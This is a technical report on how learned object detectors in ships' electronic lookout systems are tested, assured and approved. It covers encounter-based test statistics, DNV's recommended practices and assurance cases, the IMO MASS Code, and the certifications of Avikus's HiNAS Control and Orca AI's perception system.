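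False alarms need less testing. If they occur independently, 12 hours without one are enough to rule out a rate above one per four-hour watch, again with 95% confidence. But glitter on the water can cause many false alarms in one afternoon and none for the rest of the week, so those 12 hours should be spread over many days.

### Why frames do not count separately

A five-minute approach to a kayak, filmed at 25 frames a second, produces 7,500 frames but counts as only one encounter, because every frame shows the same kayak in the same light. If the kayak is red and the detector finds it in every frame, the maker still has no evidence about grey kayaks. Counting each frame as a separate test would let 12 seconds of video replace 299 encounters.

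A formula from survey statistics shows how much repeated observations are worth:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of observations in a group, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With r = 0.1, the 7,500 frames are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. With r = 0.5, they are equivalent to 2. Even 2 is too many, because the requirement concerns a report in time, and each approach tests that only once.

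Encounters can also depend on each other. Suppose a crew makes 30 approaches a day to the same towed dummy for ten days, and the correlation between results within a day is 0.2. Each day is then equivalent to 4.4 independent encounters, and the whole series to 44. If the detector never misses the dummy, those 300 approaches rule out only miss rates above 6.6%. The crew would learn more by making fewer approaches a day and varying the target, place and weather.

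### One average, or 2,304 separate results

If the tester draws 299 encounters at random from normal service and the detector misses none, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for the whole mix, however many conditions the mix contains. But it provides very little evidence about rare targets. Swimmers, containers or logs, and whales make up 0.3% of sightings in the mix assumed for the grid of conditions in an earlier section. If encounters have the same mix, a detector that misses all of these targets and nothing else would have a 41% chance of passing.

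To support a 1% miss rate separately in each of the grid's 2,304 combinations of sea, light, weather, target and distance, the tester would need 2,304 × 299 = 688,896 encounters. At 12 a day, that would take 157 years. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every combination would then fail in about 600 of them, with at least one miss in each.

### Testing fewer conditions, chosen by risk

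A tester can group conditions and concentrate on those where misses are likely and serious. Suppose 8 conditions, such as a small boat at dusk in moderate waves, each need a 1% limit on the miss rate, and 12 less critical ones each need a 5% limit. Testing them all would take 8 × 299 + 12 × 59 = 3,100 encounters, or about 260 days at 12 a day. Several crews could complete that within a few months.

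The saving assumes that the detector does no worse in the untested conditions than in the tested ones that represent them. This assumption is much safer for radar than for a learned detector, for the reasons given in the section on type approval. The choice of test conditions also assumes that the tester knows which conditions are dangerous. Simulated tests and incident reports can help the tester choose, and testing some conditions picked at random would help check that choice.

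### Shadow operation beside a crew

In shadow operation, the system runs on a working ship and records what it would have reported, while the crew navigates without it. The cameras on the Danish ferries collected data in this way on a small scale. If 100 ships each have 10 encounters a day, they reach 688,896 encounters in under two years. But most of these will be with merchant ships in good weather, so the rare combinations will have almost no data. The results also apply only to the version that was running. If the system is updated every three months, each version gets about 90,000 encounters.

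The method assumes that somebody knows what was there. Suppose the crew reports 200 boats in a month and the system reports 190, with 180 on both lists. The system found 90% of the boats the crew reported. If the crew and the system miss boats independently, there were about 211 boats, and both missed only one. But if both missed 20 low, grey boats, the system's miss rate would be 17% instead of 10%, and the two lists would be the same. Radar and AIS can add some of the missing boats, though rarely kayaks. People reviewing the video can find others, if the camera recorded them clearly enough.

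The crew's actions can also undermine the test. If the officer turns the ship away when a kayak is still 2,000 metres off, nobody learns whether the system would have reported it by 1,500 metres. Leaving out such encounters biases the result if the kayaks that officers notice early are also easier for the camera to detect. The crew must not use the system's display, because their sightings would then no longer be an independent check on the system.

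In shadow operation the second bridge lookout stays, so a miss by the system removes no protection that the ship had before. This differs from a trial in which equipment replaces that lookout in darkness. The Nautical Institute worked with Mexico and Nigeria on a paper proposing safeguards for such trials (*IMO's Maritime Safety Committee*, 2025).

### Evidence from the system's architecture

A maker can also use the system's design to argue for a low miss rate with less testing. Showing that one detector misses less than 3% takes only 99 encounters without a miss. If two such detectors use different sensors and fail independently, together they miss less than 0.09%. But different sensors often miss the same objects, as the section on sensor fusion explained, and in the worst case the combined miss rate could be as high as 3%. Confirming 0.09% directly, without assuming independence, would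 take more than 3,000 encounters.

Jokela and Kauvo require two cameras with overlapping views ahead, so that the system keeps working if one breaks. The second camera gives little protection against missed detections, however, because the same detector processes both images. If it misses a grey kayak in one image, it will probably miss it in the other.

Other design choices, such as a lower speed, make the requirement easier to meet. If the ship in the kayak example slows from 15 knots to 8, the distance covered in 160 seconds falls from 1,480 metres to about 905. At that distance the kayak spans 2.3 arcminutes instead of 1.4, which is large enough for ABB's benchmark. This assumes that the ship still turns clear in 120 seconds at the lower speed. The shipowner can measure the turning time in a day of sea trials, but the maker still has to test how often the detector finds a kayak at 905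 metres.

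## DNV's recommended practices for data-driven and AI-enabled systems

To decide whether to rely on a detector, a shipowner needs test results as well as evidence that the test conditions resemble those on the ship's route, that the rest of the system passes on what the detector finds, and that the next version is no worse. DNV addresses these needs with recommended practices, guidance documents that are binding only where a contract, rule or authority requires their use. They describe how to build an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it.

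### Six documents and their editions

Six of the practices bear on an electronic lookout:

| Practice | Subject | Date | What it would cover on a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP-0671 | AI-enabled systems | September 2023 | The whole lookout system and its use |
| RP-0665 | Machine-learning applications | October 2023 | The learned detector |
| RP-0510 | Data-driven algorithms and models | Update announced for early 2024 | Other models built from data |
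| RP-0497 | Data quality management | October 2023 | Training and test images |
| RP-0513 | Simulation models | June 2021 | A simulator used for testing |
| RP-0317 | Sensor systems | February 2021 | Cameras, radar and lidar |

The division of scope between RP-0510 and RP-0665 is unclear. RP-0510 is the older document, and DNV once presented it as the practice for machine-learning projects. RP-0665 now has that role. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes RP-0665 as a set of assurance activities and requirements for machine-learning applications. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists both RP-0665 and RP-0671 among the documents that refer to RP-0510, which indicates that RP-0665 did not replace it. In September 2026, DNV still stated on its RP-0510 page that an update would come "in the beginning of 2024", with an emphasis on "classical AI". DNV has apparently not published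 that update, and GlobalSpec lists no edition of RP-0665 after October 2023. The maker of a learned detector should therefore start with RP-0665.

DNV's *AI training course*, a two-day introduction to RP-0665, suggests what the document contains. Participants learn to determine their application's complexity level and the requirements that apply to it. The requirements cover the organisation and its data management, as well as the software's performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy, fairness and human oversight.

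DNV's *Assurance of data quality management* (2023), RP-0497, gives a method for measuring whether data meet the criteria for a particular use, but leaves the checks to the user. The maker of a detector would have to write the criteria that matter at sea, such as a requirement that no voyage supply both training and test images.

DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (RP-0513, 2021) sets out three activities for assuring simulators. The user first works out from the risk how much confidence the model needs, then checks whether the supplier is mature enough to provide it, and finally examines the model's concept, software and match with reality. For a simulated sea, the user might check whether the concept includes water drops on the camera window, and would test the match with reality by comparing detections in matched real and simulated approaches. However, RP-0513 covers only models built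 from first principles and refers users of data-driven models to RP-0510, so an image generator based on a diffusion model falls outside it. A game engine also falls partly outside it if it imitates glitter with a surface pattern instead of calculating it.

### From the system to its requirements

RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV, 2023), connects the other practices. It covers systems in any industry, but not the management systems of the companies that build or run them. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, Operations Engineer's summary of the practice, lists its six principles: a focus on stakeholders, argument from evidence, a view of the whole system, attention to risk, division into modules, and coverage of the whole life cycle.

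The work starts with a description of the system. DNV distinguishes an AI component, a unit of software that performs one function, from the AI-enabled system that contains or relies on it. On a ferry, the detector is a component, while the system also includes the cameras, the tracking software, the display and the officer. The description has to record the component's agency, meaning how much authority it has and how far it acts without human supervision. A detector has much more agency when its output steers the ship than when it draws boxes on a screen. DNV adds that greater agency can also reduce risk, if the software does the task better than people.

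The next step is to map the stakeholders and their concerns. Besides passengers, officers, the shipowner and the detector's maker, DNV includes bystanders, such as kayakers who never agreed to take part. Their interests can conflict. Kayakers want as few missed detections as possible, while officers want few false alarms, and people on a beach may object to a camera whose recordings the maker needs for retraining. Hafver's (2025) DNV presentation, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* ("A framework for safe use and quality assurance of AI"), treats assurance as the basis for agreeing on such trade-offs.

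Engineers then turn the concerns into requirements for the system and its components. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to analyse how each component could contribute to a hazard. In a road example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after the detector misses it 9 times in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. The requirement for the detector must therefore limit consecutive misses as well as the overall miss rate.

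### Why DNV divides the argument into modules

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), both of DNV, warn in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* that an assurance case for a whole ship easily becomes too rigorous and too difficult to develop and maintain. They had met this problem on an autonomous ferry project, as they explain in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025). The team tried to write a single argument that the ferry navigates safely, but it needed too many steps with too many links between them, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other all their details.

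The team instead wrote a contract for each component. A contract consists of a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, set out the contracts for avoiding collisions during a crossing. In shortened form they are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
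|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Conditions still to be specified | A safe minimum distance from obstacles |
| Motion planning | A valid route and safe distance; accurate data on obstacles and the ferry; a ferry that follows commands | Commands that keep the ferry in a safe state |
| Situational awareness | Obstacles with the properties and behaviour expected at that location | Accurate data on the obstacles' size and predicted motion, and on the ferry itself |
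| Dynamic positioning (the system that moves the ferry) | A command to follow | Movement to the commanded position, speed and heading |

An assessor can then check whether a component could break its guarantee even when all its assumptions hold, and whether one component assumes more than another guarantees. For example, if motion planning assumes that every kayak position it receives is accurate to within 10 metres, but the cameras provide positions accurate only to within 90 metres, both components may work as specified and the ferry may still hit a kayak. The companies can fix this mismatch by improving the cameras or by redesigning the ferry to need less accuracy, for instance by lowering its speed.

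The contracts are weakest on perception. Wherever the table has "accurate", Glomsrud and colleagues wrote "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" without giving a number. They worked out motion planning in detail and left the other components to later rounds, so they assume the performance that a learned detector would have to demonstrate.

DNV's recommended practices specify what counts as evidence. Observations come from trials, simulations and normal operation. Circumstantial evidence concerns the maker's competence and record. Insights come from examining how a component works inside. This is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software, so most of the evidence for a detector has to come from observations.

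### An assurance case for a coastal ferry

Suppose a ferry crosses a sound at 10 knots with an officer on the bridge and an electronic lookout that combines cameras and radar. A kayak approaching at 3 knots closes the distance by 6.7 metres per second. If tracking, the officer's reaction and the turn take 90 seconds together, the ferry needs about 600 metres, and the shipowner adds a margin of 50. The top claim could be:

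> The system reports small boats ahead, including kayaks, at 650 metres or more in at least 97% of encounters, with no more than one false alarm per four-hour watch. These figures apply in daylight, with wind up to force 3 and visibility of at least 2 kilometres, while the system shows no fault warning.

The 97% is invented. The shipowner, the maker and whoever approves the system would have to agree on it. Four modules support the claim:

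| Module | Claim | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The test encounters represent the small boats and conditions on this route | Traffic stays as it was during recording | A season of recordings from the ferry; counts by boat type and condition; a second check of the labels |
| Detector | It misses at most 1% of small boats | The camera window is clean | 299 independent test encounters without a miss |
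| Monitor | In at most 1% of encounters, the window is too dirty and the monitor gives no warning | The crew cleans the window or stops relying on the system after a warning | Salt water sprayed on the window in port; a season of window inspections compared with the monitor's log |
| Fusion | It drops at most 1% of the boats that the detector finds and keeps false alarms within the limit | Clocks and sensor alignment stay within set limits | Recorded encounters replayed without a radar echo; a review of the fusion rules; weeks of operation beside the crew |

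The three failure shares total at most 3%, which gives the 97%. Replaying encounters without a radar echo is essential because it would expose a fusion rule that deletes kayak detections when radar does not confirm them.

If the maker shows each of the three limits with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. A test of the complete system would support the 97% directly with only 99 encounters, so testing the modules separately does not reduce the amount of testing. It does make it possible to trace a failed test to a component, and it lets the camera maker and the radar maker each supply evidence for their own part.

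### True, false or uncertain

Unlike the other three modules, the data module justifies applying the test results to this route. It provides no evidence of how often the system fails. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for such cases, in which every claim is true, false or uncertain. The conclusion takes the value of the claims beneath it if the justification is true, and is uncertain if the justification is false or uncertain.

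If nobody knows whether the tested kayaks resemble the ones on the route, the top claim remains uncertain even after 299 perfect encounters. The claim could still be true, because the detector may be excellent on the route too.

Hafver and colleagues apply the rule to software that finds cracks in photographs of structures. The software found as many cracks in test images as experts did, which they count as strong evidence. But the claim was that the software equals an expert's close-up inspection, and experts might find more cracks on site than in pictures. They call such a doubt a defeater, and the top claim stays uncertain until someone resolves it. The same defeater applies to a detector that matches officers who label boats in camera images, because officers on the bridge can use binoculars.

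A claim at the bottom of the argument counts as true only if the evidence meets four conditions:

- it points consistently one way, represents the use, and includes an active search for counter-evidence;
- its interpretation is not controversial or ambiguous;
- it comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified it;
- the methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have examined them.

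The ferry's test encounters would not meet the third condition if the detector's maker ran them alone. Someone else would have to choose the boats and days, or at least check the recordings.

Other researchers express confidence as a probability. Hafver and colleagues show how their rule could be converted:

P(conclusion) = P(claims) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification))

With 95% for the detector's test results and 60% for the data, the result is 77%. Hafver and colleagues warn against using such figures, because 77% suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. The 60% would be little more than a guess. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, disagree at least in part and present a probabilistic method that they consider simple, systematic and sound. Hafver and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the DNV-led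 method on real cases.

### An assumption that fails in July

The ferry's data module depends on the assumption that traffic stays the same. Hafver and colleagues accept such an assumption without strong evidence only if someone can enforce it, or can detect that it has failed and respond. The shipowner cannot control who goes boating, so the ferry needs a way to detect a change in traffic.

Suppose the crew logs every small boat it notices ahead, about 40 a week in summer, and the software marks those that the system did not report in time. At a miss rate of 3%, one or two marked boats a week would be normal. Then a rental firm near the quay starts hiring out low, grey inflatable kayaks, and in one week six boats are marked. If the miss rate were still 3%, the chance of six or more in 40 would be only about 0.1%. The data claim is no longer true, and the top claim becomes uncertain.

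The operator can post an extra lookout or slow the ferry down while the maker films the new kayaks and retrains the detector. The new version then needs its own test encounters. The evidence for the monitor remains valid, because the monitor measures image sharpness and does not depend on the detector. The fusion evidence needs another check, because the fusion rules were set for the old detector's confidence scores and the new detector may score its boxes differently.

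As in shadow operation, the log leaves out boats that the crew also overlooks, so somebody should review a random sample of video each week.

### What the 2026 position paper adds

In March 2026, DNV (2026) announced a position paper on the foundations of trustworthy AI, with almost the same title as RP-0671. Three of its four foundations also appear in the earlier work: a model of the whole system, a modular treatment of risk, and arguments that link claims to evidence. The fourth is continuous assurance, which includes real-time monitoring, regular updates of the evidence, and reassessment of the risks and requirements.

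DNV had already called in 2023 for assurance to be repeated at least as often as the system changes. The paper mainly adds a way of organising this assurance. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the page that introduces the paper, argues that suitable assurance methods exist but work for AI only when combined with operational ones such as MLOps. MLOps is the practice of automating how a company trains, tests, releases and monitors its models. DNV also distinguishes four levels at which risks can arise: the component, the system, its operational context and its governance.

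On the ferry, every retraining could automatically start a test on stored voyages, which would block the release if the new version missed a kayak the old one found. Weekly counts from the crew's log could feed the data module, so that a run of unreported boats would change the module's status without waiting for an annual review. The rental kayaks are a change in the operational context, so a procedure triggered only by new software versions would miss them.

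Automation has limits here. A stored collection can reveal that a new version has become worse on known boats, but it cannot include boats that will appear later, and engineers who consult it after every retraining will gradually tune the detector to it. Staged approaches still need a boat and a crew. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, a thesis on continuously updated assurance cases, notes that little is known about how widely practitioners use methods for judging confidence in such cases.

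### Why there is no fixed detection threshold

Hafver's presentation describes RP-0671 as setting requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the AI component. RP-0671 itself would therefore not give the ferry's owner an answer on whether 97% is enough. One owner could require 97% from a detector and another 80% from the same model, and both could have a well-constructed assurance case.

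DNV developed the practice partly because the EU's AI Act lacks specific guidelines on how to demonstrate conformity, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2023). Because the practice covers every industry, it cannot include figures for specific objects such as kayaks. DNV also objects, as it did in 2023, to fixed validity periods for systems that change quickly.

Many safety standards assign a system to a level according to its risk and prescribe how rigorous the work must be at each level. McGeorge and Glomsrud consider it unsafe to rely on these levels when technology changes quickly, because the levels depend on past experience and a standard may preserve obsolete habits. They prefer to judge the strength of the argument directly. DNV's own practices are not uniform on this point, since RP-0665 uses complexity levels and RP-0513 derives a required confidence level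 from the risk.

Their historical example can also support the opposite view. Between 1816 and 1848, 233 boiler explosions on steamboats killed 2,562 people. Laws made owners and captains responsible for explosions they did not know how to prevent. Deaths fell sharply only after engineers understood the causes and after standards for making and operating boilers came into force. An assurance case is useful while nobody understands a technology well enough to write such a standard, but the example gives no reason to stop working towards one. In *Autonomous urban mobility*, Lera St. Clair likewise recommends assurance cases where industry standards are not yet mature.

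Without a standard, much depends on the assessor. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that different teams could write different assurance cases for the same system, all of them acceptable. An experienced assessor may ask what happens when radar does not detect a kayak, while a less experienced one may accept average performance across all boats. Anyone can look up the detection ranges required of radar. To learn the same from an assurance case, a kayaker would have to read the argument, and the companies that wrote it may keep parts of it confidential.

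The parties who agree on the threshold also have a stake in where it is set. A maker whose detector finds only 90% of kayaks can propose lowering the requirement, and the owner may agree if the alternative is to cancel the project. Stakeholder mapping should bring in the kayakers' interests, but under a voluntary practice they can't veto the threshold.

The approach has support in principle outside DNV. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls assurance cases the state of the art for autonomous systems, but notes that regulation and standards did not yet reflect this. Bureau Veritas, another classification society, has since published a guidance note, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). However, support for the general method is not an independent check of RP-0671, and nearly everything published about that practice comes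 from DNV. DNV mentions on its website that the British government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* includes the practice, but DSIT, the department responsible for the portfolio, warns in it that inclusion is not an endorsement. DNV also has a commercial interest, since its web page about the practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, presents better assurance tools as an opportunity to sell assurance services.

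### Uses at sea

The best-documented maritime case is the ferry project behind the contracts, whose reference vessel was milliAmpere 2, the prototype that later crossed the canal in Trondheim using only cameras. DNV led the project with the ferry company Zeabuz, Marine Technologies and NTNU, and Norway's maritime authorities sat in the reference group. The project was due to end in mid-2023, shortly before DNV published RP-0671, so it is better evidence of where the method came from than of how well the finished practice works. The chief executive of Zeabuz told Lera St. Clair that building trust in the ferry system would take about as many resources as designing and building it. A small detector maker might struggle to find those resources. Reusable patterns for common arguments could reduce the work, and DNV is funding doctoral research on them at a partner university.

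A second project, SAFEMATE, tested autonomous navigation functions in bridge simulators and on the ferry *Bastø VI*, which runs between Moss and Horten on the Oslo fjord. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* says the project helped develop rules, metrics and test simulators, and contributed to a new class notation for autonomous and remotely operated ships. These can be used to assess later systems, but neither project has published an assurance case that shipowners could use as a model for their own, with a measured miss rate for a learned detector.

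## How classification societies and the IMO approve such systems today

DNV's recommended practices leave the shipowner, the maker and whoever approves the system to agree how often a detector must find an object such as a kayak. The MASS Code, which IMO (2026) adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), similarly sets goals for autonomous ships and leaves each Administration to agree the pass marks with the applicant.

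### Which ships and systems the Code covers

The maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, broadly those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, although much of the published evidence on detection comes from ferries such as milliAmpere 2. Even for cargo ships, it applies only where the Administration considers complying with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

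The Code clearly covers a detector that feeds an autonomous navigation system, even with a crew on board to do other work. It is less clear whether the Code covers an advisory electronic lookout. According to the preamble, more automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. But IMO defines "autonomous" as determining control actions without human intervention, and its definition of a control action includes acquiring and analysing information. Read literally, these definitions could make a camera system that analyses its own images autonomous, even if an officer makes every decision. An Administration could also treat the system as an ordinary aid to the crew, in which case the Code would not apply.

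### What the Code requires of situational awareness

Chapter 16 divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship has to meet the requirements only for the parts that run autonomously or by remote control. For situational awareness, section 16.4.2 requires the navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness for the purpose of ensuring safe navigation". Three expected performances explain what this means. The system should:

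- continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation;
- continuously analyse the situation, including what is around the ship, and predict how it will develop;
- make this information and analysis accessible as necessary.

The section specifies no objects, detection range, miss rate or false alarm rate, whereas IMO's radar standard sets a minimum range for each kind of target. One electronic lookout might report kayaks at 1,500 metres in 99% of encounters, and another at 300 metres in 60%. Both would monitor and analyse continuously, so the word "adequate" would be the section's only basis for distinguishing them.

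Chapter 6 sets the standard for "adequate" as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The applicant develops evaluation criteria from this principle, the Code's requirements and a risk assessment, then agrees them with the Administration. Developing criteria for the lookout function is difficult because there is no established miss rate for human lookouts, and the Danish ferry study did not provide one.

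The ship must also comply with the collision regulations, including the duty to keep a lookout by hearing. Chapter 16 has no expected performance for detecting fog signals, so the applicant has to propose one.

IMO could add figures later without rewriting the chapter. A ship can satisfy a requirement in this part of the Code by achieving the expected performances or, for some or all of the design, by complying with other IMO instruments. If IMO adopts a performance standard for camera-based detection, an Administration could accept compliance with it as evidence under 16.4.2.

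### Finding people in the water

Chapter 21, on search and rescue, covers what happens once the master knows that somebody needs help. The ship should have a plan for assisting people in distress and carry rescue equipment that works without a crew. Survivors need somewhere safe to stay on board and a way to talk to the remote operations centre, the place ashore where people monitor or control the ship.

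The chapter does not require the ship to detect people in the water. On a conventional ship, the lookout does this under the STCW convention. The Code lets an Administration consider STCW's watchkeeping standards for staff in the remote operations centre, so the Administration could require them to look for survivors. But these staff depend on the ship's cameras, and without a detection requirement, even a ship with excellent rescue equipment could fail to notice a person in the water.

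### Detecting when conditions exceed the design

The IMO distinguishes the limits of each autonomous system, its operational design domain (ODD), from the ship's operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do safely as an integrated whole. Section 8.3.2.2 requires each system to operate within its ODD and to be able to detect whether it is doing so.

Suppose that a detector's ODD requires visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The ship's envelope allows 2 kilometres, provided that the radar works and she slows to 8 knots. As fog thickens, the Code's terms apply like this:

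| Visibility | Detector | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km | Within its ODD | Normal operation |
| 3 km | Outside its ODD | Degraded state, but still within the envelope at 8 knots |
| 1 km | Outside its ODD | Outside the envelope, so she enters a fallback state, such as holding position |

If the fallback state fails too, the ship follows a contingency plan. Chapter 13 also calls for an alert when a critical system exceeds its ODD or is about to. With a visibility sensor, the software can give this alert when visibility drops to 6 kilometres and is still falling.

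At 3 kilometres, the middle row, the ship relies more on radar, which often fails to detect kayaks. The risk assessment in chapter 7 should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Heavy rain, for example, can both degrade the camera image and make small boats harder to detect by radar. An Administration could use this provision to reject a calculation that simply multiplies the miss rates of radar and camera.

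How strict Section 8.3.2.2 is depends on what the ODD covers. If the ODD lists only wind, waves, light and visibility, a few instruments can check it, and the system would comply even if the detector failed to recognise ice on a clear, calm day. An Administration could require the ODD to describe the expected objects and waters too, but checking those would need a monitor for unfamiliar scenes, and such monitors produce false warnings. The Code does not specify how quickly or reliably a system must detect that it has left its ODD.

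A detector can also miss a boat in conditions well within its ODD, and the system then raises no alert because it detects no problem. The Code requires crew or remote operators to be able and prepared to take over at any time, and to have ample time and information to do so. This helps with a missed boat only if somebody is already watching the camera view or looking out of the window.

### Software principles and retraining

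Chapter 10 lists eight principles for software: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. It does not mention machine learning, so an Administration has to work out what each principle means for a learned detector.

Explainability looks the most difficult to achieve, because IMO asks for software that is explainable "for all decision-making processes" and nobody can read a detector's weights as rules. In the same paragraph, IMO also asks that relevant personnel understand the technology and how developers built it, with auditable methods and data sources, which is easier to meet. A maker could document which voyages supplied the training images, who labelled them and how the detector performed in each condition, but this would not explain why the detector missed a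 particular kayak.

The principle on bias is one sentence, without examples. An obvious example for a lookout would be a detector that misses the fishing boats of one region, but the Code has no provision for separate miss rates by type of boat.

The reliability principle calls for testing throughout the software's life, which should include each retrained version. It is less clear whether retraining also requires a new survey of the ship. The Code's list of changes that can lead to an additional survey includes updates that may affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability. A retrained detector may be as compatible, secure and stable as the old one and still miss boats that the old one found. The list is not exhaustive, so an Administration can add retraining to it. At a minimum, a software change should prompt a review of the concept of operations, the document that describes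 how the ship will operate and within what limits.

### Five steps to a certificate

The approval process builds on MSC.1/Circ.1455, the IMO guidelines for approving alternatives to the usual rules. The table's last column gives invented examples for an electronic lookout on an autonomous cargo ship.

| Step | Main work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Concept of operations; high-level risk assessment | The ship sails a coastal route by day, with a remote operator on watch |
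| Preliminary approval | Full risk assessment; division of tasks between people and software; test plan | The parties agree on a 1% miss rate for small boats and plan 299 encounters |
| Testing | Simulation, system tests and full-scale tests | The maker runs simulated approaches, then real ones with a towed dummy |
| Final approval | Results linked to the test plan; survey of the ship | The Administration compares the misses with the agreed limit |
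| Operation | Conditions on use; new risk assessment where assumptions change | The owner wants to sail at night |

IMO expects the design to be clear enough by the end of the second step for the parties to set performance criteria that tests can verify. The design documents should therefore include a detection range and miss rate at this point, although the Code does not require anyone to publish those documents. The test plan should also cover unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states.

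Simulation can support the evidence, but it should not replace full-scale testing. The Code sets no minimum number of full-scale encounters, so a trial with ten kayaks counts as a full-scale test, just as one with 299 does.

A ship can start operating before all the tests are finished. Once the individual systems have passed their tests, the Administration may issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area. During this time, the ship should have extra protection, such as operating in a different mode from the final design. For a detector, this could be a period of shadow operation.

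The final certificate comes with a record of the ship's autonomous functions and its environmental, geographical and operational limits. The record's standard form has no entry for detection performance, so an inspector in port could learn from it the maximum wave height in which the ship may sail, but not how often its lookout system misses small boats.

### DNV's guideline for autonomous ships

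The Code's certificate covers a whole ship. A manufacturer that wants to sell the same product for many ships needs approval for the product itself, which classification societies offer under their own guidelines.

DNV's guideline is CG-0264, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), first published in 2018. It is specific to ships, whereas RP-0671 covers AI in any industry. It describes one process for qualifying the concept of a ship and another for qualifying a system. DNV also builds on MSC.1/Circ.1455 and acts as a third-party verifier for the flag state. In DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the engineer Mariah Kurtinaitis Joukes explains that where no rules exist, the applicant describes what it wants to do, identifies the risks and then reduces them.

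Since January 2025, DNV has also offered AROS class notations, labels that show what a ship's autonomous functions can do. *AROS Class Notations* distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. The difference between decision support and supervised autonomy matters for a detector because the officer decides whether to follow the system's advice in decision support, while in supervised autonomy the system acts without waiting for the officer, who can stop or override it.

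### Avikus: from design to type approval

HiNAS Control, made by the HD Hyundai subsidiary Avikus, combines data from navigation sensors, assesses the risk of collision and can steer the ship. Its route to approval took several years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Avikus and DNV begin working together |
| September 2023 | DNV issues a design verification report; the Liberian ship registry gives approval in principle |
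| September 2024 | Avikus aims for type approval by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | DNV certifies the design |
| April 2026 | Avikus announces type approval |

DNV announced the 2023 report and described the product as a system that enables ships to avoid collisions autonomously while assisting navigators. A year later, the system was entering its testing phase under CG-0264. In MarineLink's *Avikus Targets DNV Type Approval for Its Autonomous Vessel Technology* (2024), the chief executive of Avikus said "unexpected challenges" had arisen because nobody had done this before, and that the two companies were still establishing the verification methods.

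The June 2025 certificate covered only the design. According to Avikus (2025), it confirmed that HiNAS Control followed the guidance on decision support, collision avoidance and navigation functions in the 2021 edition of CG-0264. Vidar Dolonen, DNV's regional manager for Korea and Japan, called the certificate a step towards an AROS notation with decision support as the mode of operation.

*Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reports that HiNAS Control received type approval about 15 months after the original target. Avikus says it is the first mass-produced system of its kind for several types of ship to receive international certification, and that it has received more than 500 orders. According to the company, DNV evaluated collision avoidance by checking the alarms, the display of navigational information and the control of the ship. Avikus also says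 the product detects vessels and obstacles, but it does not list detection among the functions that DNV verified.

DNV may still have tested detection, because a system can avoid only objects it has detected. But a tester can also check collision avoidance by feeding the software simulated targets with known positions, which would not test the cameras. The announcement gives no miss rate, detection range or list of test reports. A list of supporting documents, like the one in DNV's certificate for VisionMaster Net, would let a shipowner see whether any tests covered small boats.

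Avikus states that ships can now install the system without additional verification. This is the usual benefit of type approval for the control software. Skipping this verification is more doubtful for the cameras, because their performance depends on their height above the water, which varies between ships. The certificate may set conditions for mounting the cameras, but the announcement lists none.

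### Orca AI: a certificate for perception

ClassNK's qualification of Orca AI is closer to what a buyer of an electronic lookout needs, because it concerns perception itself. *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), a press release from Orca AI, describes a system of three units with colour and thermal cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the ship. The system sends data on the objects it tracks to the autonomous navigation system of DFFAS+, a 51-company Japanese project that aims to bring fully autonomous ships into commercial use.

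According to the release, ClassNK confirmed that the system meets "the performance requirements for autonomous navigation", but the release does not list those requirements. Orca AI's technical director mentions work with ClassNK on perception accuracy, sensor fusion and benchmarking, so there were probably measurements, but the release contains no results. It is also unclear whether the tests included kayaks or whether anyone counted misses per encounter.

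The qualification applies to the system's use within DFFAS+, and the release refers to autonomous navigation in Japanese waters. The qualification therefore gives little support for using the cameras on another ship off Norway, where the boats, light and weather differ. It also does not cover the software that decides how to manoeuvre. The project's flagship, *Genbu*, has separate approvals as a ship: a notation from ClassNK and a certificate from Japan's transport ministry.

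The announcements compare as follows:

| | Orca AI, 2026 | HiNAS Control, 2025 | HiNAS Control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society and certificate | ClassNK technology qualification | DNV design certificate | DNV type approval |
| Function examined | Detecting and tracking objects | Design of decision support, collision avoidance and navigation | Collision avoidance, alarms, display and ship control |
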